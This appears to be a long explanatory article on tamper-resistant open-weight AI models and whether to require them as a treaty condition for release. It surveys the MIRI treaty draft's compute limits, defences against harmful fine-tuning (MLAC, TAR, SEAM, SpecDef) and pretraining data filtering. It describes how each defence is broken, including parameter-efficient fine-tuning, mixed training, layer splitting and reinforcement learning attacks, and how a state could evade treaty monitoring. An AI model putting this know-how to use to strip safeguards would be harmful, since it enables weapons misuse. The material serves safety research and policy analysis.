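# Tamper-resistant base models as a treaty condition for releasing open AI models

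## Open-weight models in a treaty and the proposed release condition

A tamper-resistant base model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model built so that later retraining does not easily give it a dangerous ability. Researchers have worked on such models mainly to make it safer to release models openly, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Tamper resistance could also be useful in an international treaty. Several proposals would have states limit the very large training runs that produce the most capable AI systems. Openly released models would remain in circulation under such a limit, and a state could secretly train one of them further with little computing power. A treaty could address this by permitting open release only for models that resist harmful retraining.

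No known draft treaty contains that exact rule. It combines technical work on safer open models with separate proposals for AI treaties, both developed mostly for other purposes.

### Weights, training and release

The models at issue are large neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a leading model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts these numbers automatically. It begins with pre-training, a long run over an enormous body of text and other data, which gives the model its general abilities and produces a base model. Any training after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use post-training to turn a base model into a helpful assistant and to make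 it refuse dangerous requests.

The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that no single measure is perfect, but a FLOP count gives a treaty a threshold that is easy to state.

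An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once it has published the weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call weight releases irreversible for this reason. They add that users can readily remove a model's guardrails after release, and that later improvements can make a model much more capable than it was in its developer's tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also says that release creates permanent and widely distributed access. Any rule about which models may be released therefore has to be applied before release.

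### What a limit on training runs leaves open

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and some AI research. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit the FLOP used in training.

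| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | More than 7.3 days |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |

The draft measures computing speed in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The times assume efficient use of the chips. The figure of 73 days is ten times the 7.3 days that Scher and colleagues give for a run a tenth as large.

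The draft sets a separate limit for post-training because of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were, or soon would be, open. The draft treats any further training of these models as post-training. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they aim only to stop large modifications.

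A second set of rules, on hardware, requires only clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. This threshold is based partly on what inspectors could hope to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

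Under these thresholds, a state could secretly carry out banned post-training on a cluster too small to require declaration. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would let anyone retrain it with up to 10^22 FLOP, one four-hundredth of that amount, without telling anybody. A cheating state could keep the same 16 chips running and, after about ten weeks, reach the amount of post-training that the draft bans. Informants and intelligence services might still expose the project.

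Scher and colleagues leave small runs alone because models trained at the 10^22 FLOP scale have so far appeared innocuous. That is evidence about models trained from scratch, but it tells us much less about spending 10^22 FLOP on a model already trained with hundreds of times as much. They count new methods that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" among the major risks to the agreement (inference is the running of a finished model). They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If fine-tuning followed that trend, which the estimate does not establish, developers could achieve more each year under a fixed FLOP limit.

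The wider literature on verifying AI treaties has a similar gap, partly by choice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Covering smaller uses would require more precise methods and intrusion into ordinary people's computers. They see this restriction as partly a benefit because it limits government overreach, but acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even when deployed on a small scale. Wasil and colleagues aim their ten methods at unauthorised training runs and data centres, and warn that one method, monitoring energy use, may detect only large violations.

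Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to identifying the problem. They write that fine-tuning might create the risk if generally capable models exist that cannot yet do some dangerous task. They hope instead that any dangerous model would first require pre-training, which needs the most computing power and is therefore the easiest stage to monitor. Once a sufficiently capable model is open, anyone who fine-tunes it can skip that stage.

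### The rule itself

The release condition would close part of this gap from the side of the model. Written as a treaty clause, it could read:

> No Party shall release, or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to release, the weights of an AI model unless tests before release show that the model meets the agreed standard of tamper resistance.

Tampering here means changing a model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes while running (its activations), to remove a safeguard or restore a blocked ability. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a model withstands before the blocked behaviour or ability returns. A usable standard would have to list the blocked abilities, specify how much tampering testers must try, and set the score at which a model fails. As a purely illustrative example, it might require that after fine-tuning with up to 10^21 FLOP on any data the testers can obtain,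 a model does no better on a test of weapons-related virology than a reference model that everyone accepts as harmless.

The unit used to measure tamper resistance also matters. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, notes that researchers generally count the fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) that a safeguard survives. But steps differ in size, and the relevant measure for a treaty would be the computing power, money, data, skill and time needed to undo the protection.

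If the developer publishes the base model, both it and the assistant made from it have to meet the condition, because a state would start from whichever published version is easiest to tamper with.

The release condition differs from a ban on open weights, which forbids publication whatever the model's properties. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes that position on models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, calling the release of their weights irresponsible. The release condition would allow the release of a capable model if it lacked that particular ability and continued to lack it under attack.

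An ordinary safety test examines the model as the developer built it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, describes the usual complaint that bad actors will instead use a modified copy, which can take only minutes to make. When Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, the model answered. The article argues that the complaint is unpersuasive because people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. That is a fair reason to review both open and closed models, but it does not make a test of the original model more informative about modified copies, which the release condition would have examiners test.

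Treaty proposals use much the same vocabulary for tamper-proof chips, which are a separate safeguard from tamper-resistant models. The MIRI draft calls for tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys a chip when it detects interference. A self-destructing model is software trained so that attempts to adapt it to a harmful task fail or ruin its general performance. Protected hardware helps only where the treaty's authorities can install or inspect it, whereas protection in the weights is present in every copy, including copies on chips that no inspector has found.

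Most parts of the proposed condition already have advocates. In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends tamper-resistant designs and standards with clear thresholds for open release. *Beyond the Binary* calls for tiered access and for release decisions based on concrete, testable safety criteria. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could make risk evaluations and mitigations a minimum safety bar. The closest the MIRI document comes is one line in an appendix on preparatory steps, which urges the United States to work with China on standards for open model weights and evaluations, with biological weapons as the example. None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a rule for publishing weights.

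### Refusing a request and lacking the ability

A model may fail to help with a weapon because it learned in post-training to refuse, or because it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer. A test that only asks the model questions may not show which reason applies. Retraining the model does, because refusal training leaves the ability intact and retraining can easily undo the refusal.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al.) reports that earlier work had shown a few steps of fine-tuning remove ordinary refusals from large language models (LLMs) and undo "unlearning", which is training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. The second result is a bigger problem for a treaty, because an unlearned model can appear to lack knowledge that is still easy to recover. Such a model would pass a standard that required only that the knowledge appear to be missing.

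Removing harmful material from the training data appears to resist hostile fine-tuning better than adding defences after training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found that removing the material was over ten times more effective. However, someone who has the missing material can still try to teach it to the model, and a state is more likely to have it than a lone criminal.

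### The argument for the condition

The case for putting this rule in a treaty depends on six premises. If any one fails for a given state and a given ability, the rule does little against that state, though it may still hinder weaker actors.

1. A state could gain a forbidden ability by cheaply retraining a permitted model. Scher and Thiergart supply the general form of this worry, and the MIRI cap on post-training seems to presuppose it. The forbidden ability needs care, however. MIRI's target is superintelligence, and it is a long way from there to a small run that adds a weapons skill to an existing model. The draft has no specific prohibition on the latter below its monitoring line, so a treaty with a release condition would have to say which abilities it forbids.

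2. Protection raises the cost of that retraining. This is the best-supported premise. Tamirisa et al. report safeguards that survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps where earlier ones fell within a few, and the UK AISI result on training data points the same way.

3. The rise is large enough to matter to a state. Scher and Thiergart offer a yardstick, which they devised for verification and enforcement and not for safeguards inside models. Because a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, they argue, such measures should raise the cost of a violation by several factors of ten, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They allow that weaker measures can still help in combination. But a multiple says little without its starting point. If retraining an unprotected model takes an hour on 16 H100s, a hundredfold increase brings it to about four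 days, and the run still ends below MIRI's monitoring line. Skill may not add much to the barrier either: *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that as AI agents take over the engineering, tamper resistance largely comes down to added cost.

4. The protection covers what the state wants. Discussion of open release has centred on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and a developer can only block abilities that someone has thought to list. A state might prefer help with cyberattacks, or with AI research itself.

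5. Other parties can check compliance. Wasil and colleagues leave it to future work to show how an international authority would confirm that required evaluations took place. Scher and Thiergart list the difficulties: making sure that the model under test is the right one, keeping both sides' secrets, and getting evaluations to measure what they should. Open weights do ease the first two, since anybody can download the published model and attack it, but a failure found at that point comes too late.

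6. No unprotected substitute is at hand. As things stood in late 2025 this was false for a good many abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open weights of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1 or Google's Gemma family. Age would normally erode the value of such models, as newer ones overtook them. The MIRI draft would slow that process down. It bans new training above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than some existing open models took, and it restricts the research that would get more out of each operation. Under those limits a new protected model might be no better than an old unprotected one, and a cheating state would simply take the old one. The condition would have most to do where a developer holds a stronger model, trained before the treaty and still closed, and wants to publish it.

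## Training models to resist or collapse under harmful fine-tuning

To meet the release condition, a model must stay safe after others retrain it, and some researchers now train models specifically for this. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) survey fifteen such defences in *A Few Steps Further* and find two strategies. Anchoring tries to keep the model from learning the harmful task. Self-destruction lets the model learn the task but ruins its general ability in the process, so the attacker doesn't get a useful model.

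Both strategies exploit the way training works. The loss measures how badly a model does at a task, and its gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. The starting weights affect where training ends up and how fast it gets there. A developer who publishes weights chooses the attacker's starting point, and can look for one from which harmful training goes badly.

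### Task blocking

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this search under the name of task blocking. The released model should be so poor a start for the harmful task that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. They score a defence by comparing the two starts. For an adversary with n training examples,

advantage(n) = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

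where both attempts may search over the same range of training settings. A fully blocked model has an advantage of zero or less.

This would be an attractive standard for a treaty. If public weights give a cheating state no head start, the state has to go back to pre-training, the easiest stage to monitor. However, the formula counts examples, which a state can usually collect. A treaty would need to measure the computing power an adversary saves by starting from the released weights. Henderson and colleagues define this second measure but leave it to later work.

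Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker. Starting from the current weights θ, it takes k steps of fine-tuning on the harmful task and so produces a series of altered copies, θ₁ to θₖ. It also learns its own output layer and its own learning rate, so the simulated attacker improves as the defence does. The outer loop then returns to θ and changes it so that the altered copies do badly at the harmful task while θ itself still does well at a desired one. With H for the harmful-task loss and D for the desired-task loss, the objective is:

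minimise over θ: D(θ) − (1/k) · [H(θ₁) + H(θ₂) + … + H(θₖ)]

Because of the minus sign, training favors a high harmful loss after the attack. Earlier methods for removing information from a model used only the loss before the attack.

On a yes-or-no task, a model can satisfy this objective by giving the wrong answer every time, which produces a very high loss, but an attacker would then only have to reverse its answers. MLAC prevents this by letting the simulated attacker recalibrate the model's outputs before they are scored.

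Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep identifying each person's occupation but be useless for identifying gender. First they replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. They then ran 50,000 outer steps of MLAC and attacked the resulting model. Each attacker had 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings, with runs of up to 1,000 steps, and could tune those settings on the full evaluation data, an advantage real attackers would lack. They repeated the search six times.

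The blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as a model with random weights, regardless of how many examples the attacker had. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough. An older censoring method, equivalent to MLAC with no simulated steps, made no apparent difference, so the simulated steps seem to have caused the blocking. The blocked model also learned occupations from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had trained on that task.

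The result is a proof of concept on an easy case. Pre-training gives a tiny network only a modest head start over random weights on a task like this, so MLAC had little advantage to remove, whereas a leading model's head start is enormous. MLAC also requires a known harmful task and data that represents it.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

Tamirisa et al. brought the approach to large language models with a method named Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). MLAC did not transfer well. When Tamirisa et al. trained a model to maximise the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss explode in the first few attack steps and stay low in the later ones. TAR keeps the two loops but changes what the outer loop asks for. To block weapons knowledge, it works as follows:

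1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa et al. use one that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards fixed random values, while training on harmless text continues.
2. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps. For biosecurity it draws on six simulated attackers with different data and learning rates, some of which begin with harmless text and switch partway.
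3. At intervals along that run, TAR measures the entropy of the copy's predictions on other hazardous text. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its bets evenly over its whole vocabulary, which amounts to pure guessing. The tamper-resistance loss R falls as entropy rises.
4. On harmless text, TAR measures a second loss that preserves ordinary ability. It combines the usual prediction loss P with a penalty if the model's activations h drift from those of the model in step 1.
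5. The outer loop updates the original weights to lower both losses, discards the attacked copy and starts again. Tamirisa et al. ran 750 rounds.

In symbols, with θ₀ for the weights after step 1 and the weighting that Tamirisa et al. chose for biosecurity:

minimise over θ: 4 · average of R(attack(θ)) + P(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

With billions of weights, it takes too much computation to work out exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 further training steps. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original weights.

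Tamirisa et al. used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They blocked its knowledge in three domains and tested that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons work. Guessing scores 25%. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the after-attack columns are averages over 24 to 26 attacks. For comparison, it includes a version of MLAC that Tamirisa et al. adapted to language models.

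| Domain | No protection | Adapted MLAC, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge: no protection / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 50.6 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

On average, the attacks recovered little, but TAR lowered general knowledge by 7 to 13 points. Training against simulated attacks accounts for most of the resistance. After attacks, the biosecurity score rose to 61.6 with the initial safeguard alone, but was 35.5 with the simulated attacks alone, almost the same as with full TAR. General knowledge was also higher than with full TAR, at 62.5, when only the simulated attacks were used. The initial safeguard mainly lowers the biosecurity score before any attack.

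An average over many attacks overstates the protection, though, because a state would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa et al. concede that TAR does not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common and cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expect that developers could fix such weaknesses. For example, one kind of attack that mixed harmless and hazardous training brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7, but only to 29.7 after they added a version of it to the simulated attackers. But developers can do this only for attacks they know about before release.

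TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Tamirisa et al. trained the model to keep preferring refusals to harmful answers after simulated attacks. After real attacks, attempts to draw out harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any tampering, such attempts succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

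Tamirisa et al. trained on eight Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but they do not give the running time. As a rough measure of the effort, training took 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 in total, to protect a model against real attacks of about 500 steps. They list the computation needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

The preprint's abstract says that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the abstract that Tamirisa et al. published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 says hundreds. According to an appendix, outside researchers had found that the result of a 1,000-step attack changed with the order of the training data. Tamirisa et al. traced this to a software fault that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used only data orders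 already used in training. They also found hazardous text in the supposedly harmless dataset. After they corrected both faults, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied after that. The table above uses the corrected figures. The preprint's main results, which include attacks of up to 5,000 steps, give a more favorable 31.3 for biosecurity after attacks.

For a treaty, the difference between hundreds and thousands of steps matters less than it seems, because both take little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each step covers 64 passages of about 256 tokens, 500 steps on this model take roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and 5,000 steps take ten times that. Even on a model a hundred times larger, 5,000 steps would stay well below the 10^22 FLOP that the MIRI draft lets anyone use without a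 report. Tamirisa et al. designed TAR to resist attackers with a limited budget, and say that attackers can eventually get around it.

### How a starting point can slow training

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show what such a defence does. Let its skill at the harmful task be the product a × b, where 0 means no skill and 1 means full skill. The attacker's loss is then ½(1 − ab)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of fine-tuning changes the weights as follows:

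a ← a + 0.1 · b · (1 − ab)

b ← b + 0.1 · a · (1 − ab)

The change in each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are small, neither changes much. The developer can exploit this by releasing the model with both weights close to zero.

| Starting value of both weights | Skill at release | Steps to reach a skill of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 107 |
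| 0 | 0 | Never, without a nudge |

The second model would pass a short test, because its skill is still only 0.03 after 30 steps, long after the unprotected model has finished learning. By step 59, its skill reaches 0.92. The loss surface is almost flat near the starting point, so the attack appears to fail until the weights reach a steeper region.

Making the plateau longer gives the developer only limited protection. While the weights are small, each step multiplies them by about 1.1, so starting them a hundred times closer to zero adds only 48 steps to the attack. If both weights are exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and training never begins, but the attacker can add a small random number to each weight and then train. An attacker who knows about the trick can set both weights to 0.5 and finish in 16 steps.

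In a real network, nobody knows in advance which of billions of weights to reset, and Henderson and colleagues point out that resetting large parts of a model discards the pre-training that made it useful. The defence can therefore delay an attacker. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR's biosecurity safeguard, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, where pure guessing would give 11.76. The plateau in the loss grew longer as Tamirisa et al. lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64. Zloczower and colleagues use a similar picture of a plateau and a slope, but caution that it is one possible mechanism and may not describe every anchoring defence. They also stress that the developer has to stop training when it releases the model, after which the attacker chooses how long to train.

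### Linking harmful learning to collapse

If slowing the attacker only delays harmful fine-tuning, a developer might prefer that the attack make the model useless. TAR does this to some extent by accident. Tamirisa et al. found that where TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge is low too. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) make this collapse the goal of training. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but still let the attacker rely on its gradient. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that following that gradient damages its other capabilities.

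Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary, benign tasks. An attacker who takes a small step of size s moves the weights by −s·g. To a first approximation, this changes the benign loss by −s·(g · b). When the two gradients point in opposite directions, g · b is negative and the benign loss goes up, so each step towards the harmful skill is a step away from general competence. SEAM trains for this by adding the cosine of the angle between the gradients to its objective:

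minimise over θ: U(θ) + F(θ) + 0.01 · cos(g, b)

The term U rewards a high loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training steps and the damage has time to build up. F trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. Lowering the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by measuring each gradient at two nearby points. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability, which confirms that this term causes the collapse.

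Their main tests used Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights. SEAM trained it for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples. Its average score on four tests of general ability went from 51.6 to 50.8, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. In one experiment they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked with others that it had not met:

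| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, no protection (%) | Harmfulness, SEAM (%) | General ability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^-5 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 × 10^-5 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 8 × 10^-5 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 1 × 10^-4 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 2 × 10^-4 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model kept a general score of about 49 or more throughout. The protected model ended up either mostly harmless or broken under every attack except the mildest, shown in the first row. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%, and the protected model narrowly met both conditions after that attack. They report that no attack in their main set compromised the protected model, and that restoring a collapsed model is extremely hard.

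SEAM's weak point is an attacker who trains the model on harmful and benign tasks at once. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses. If their cosine is −0.9, which is close to perfect opposition, the best compromise direction lowers the harmful loss at 22% of the speed of a direct attack and also improves general ability. SEAM then slows the attacker but doesn't make the model collapse. This reasoning holds only for small steps near the starting point, and SEAM did well in some tests of mixed training. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise benign training set, harmfulness reached 9.5%, against 76.6% without protection. Wang and colleagues also say that SEAM withstood attacks with an added term for benign tasks. But they leave to future research attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's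 abilities, which is roughly what a weapons programme would attempt. They also have not tested SEAM on very large models.

### Later variants and a limit on slowing

Zloczower and colleagues describe two other designs. CTRAP simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed error token. SDD trains a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that unlearning this habit also damages its ability to follow instructions. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving whoever strips out the safety training.

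The tests of TAR and SEAM relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies examples for the model to imitate. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning is the more dangerous attack, because it removes safety training more effectively, improves performance on harmful tasks and does little damage to general ability. The paper's defence reduces the model's uncertainty when it answers harmful queries and adds a mechanism that makes the model's abilities collapse under harmful reinforcement learning. This kind of attack matters a good deal when the attacker is a state, which may want the model to learn a skill for which no examples exist.

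The strongest results of 2026 against ordinary fine-tuning come with a proof of their own limits. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, present a method called SpecDef that needs no simulated attacks. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the strongest effects of their matrices by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but its loss surface becomes extremely steep. On a steep surface an attacker has to take tiny steps or overshoot. For well-behaved losses, the fastest method that uses only gradients needs about

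√(2 · L · d² / ε) steps

where L is the steepest curvature, d the distance to a solution and ε the error the attacker will accept. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by 100. SpecDef aims to go further, to the point where the only safe learning rates are too small to teach the model anything.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to Llama-3.1-8B after an unlearning method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning brought the WMDP score back above 60%. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, the model broke down within about 13 steps at all five learning rates they tried, and its score stayed near 20%. SpecDef barely changed the model's general ability before the attack, and applying it to a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. However, it impedes all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning.

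The two-weight model shows both the trick and the answer to it. With a = 100 and b = 0.001 the harmful skill is 0.1. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 pushes b to about 9 and the product to about 900, and training blows up. But a = b = 0.316 gives the same product and so the same behaviour. An attacker who rewrites the weights that way reaches a skill of 0.9 in 22 steps. (A much smaller learning rate would also work here. SpecDef counts on the fact that many language models stop learning at rates below about 10^-6.)

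An attacker can do much the same to a real model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's extra layers back into the originals. They also prove, more generally, that splitting each layer into k layers can reduce the largest stretching factor to its k-th root. Splitting each layer into four, for example, reduces a factor of 10,000 to 10. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to the size of the enlarged model, but only with the logarithm of the developer's factor, so the developer cannot prevent the attack by choosing a larger factor.

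The scope of this proof is debatable. It covers defences that work by controlling how fast training converges, and Rosati and colleagues think there are few other ways to make training slow. Henderson and colleagues had hoped to trap the attacker in a poor local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the loss. Rosati and colleagues reply that such traps are rare in deep networks, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that random noise in training can move a model out of them. They also think it won't work to start the model far from any harmful solution, because pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Their proof does not rule out a defence like SEAM, which targets the usefulness of the attacked model as well as the speed of the attack. But defences of both kinds have done badly in outside tests, as the title of *Open-Weight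 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests. Rosati and colleagues conclude that progress against capable attackers will require methods that don't rely on slowing training. One candidate is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model.

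## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the base model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas refusal training and unlearning can leave it in the weights for an attacker to uncover. Teaching a model the contents of several thousand virology papers takes far more data than the few hundred examples that can teach it to stop refusing.

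O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this difference directly in *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind the UK AISI's tenfold figure. They compared models that had never seen material on biological threats with models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. When they fine-tuned both on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge soon came back, while the models that had never seen the material did no better on biological threats than before. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to biology, so the facts that reappeared must still have been in the weights.

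### The Deep Ignorance models

The full filter has two stages. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics close to biological weapons, which gave a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. In the first stage, documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, as about 92% did. In the second, a small classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled documents selects which of the rest to remove. Because simple word searches handle most of the material, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training the model took.

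O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main training run, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two blocked terms, 8.4% of the total. Their "strong" filter applied the same rule in a shorter final stage that used more specialised data. The "weak" filter used the classifier in that stage, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Even the classifier discards a lot of harmless science. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that when it catches 98% of the target material, only 44% of its flags are correct.

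O'Brien and colleagues trained each model, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biosecurity part of WMDP, the test that Tamirisa et al. had used for TAR. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this part, close to the unfiltered model's 50%, so they dropped questions that other models had guessed from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions, which presents the options separately and scores the model by the probability it assigns to each one.

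On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, though defences added after training lowered the score even more. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss in performance on 53 subjects outside the filtered area, or on tests of common sense and reading.

The main attack was to fine-tune the models for two passes through all 24,453 documents, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed every weight, and two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which TAR does not withstand. The filtered models resisted tampering best in every test except a multiple-choice one in which the attacker altered the model's activations.

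The phrase "up to 10,000 steps" refers to the length of the attack and does not mean that the protection was still intact at the end. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false statements about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false information made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit quirks in the test.

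### What the tenfold advantage compares

The tenfold figure compares how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand with how much a model protected after pre-training can. Post-training defences usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used Circuit-Breaking as their main comparison because an earlier benchmark had found it the most tamper-resistant method. Circuit-Breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text still do. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to bring out harmful behaviour and then trains against that behaviour. They left out TAR because it is expensive and delicate, and because other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

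Other studies find quite different ratios. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages by cutting either whole documents or single tokens. Both studies compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

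| Study | Knowledge removed | Weights | Fine-tuning to undo filtering, as a multiple of that for a later defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | More than 10 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 6.5 to 7 |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford, single tokens | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 |

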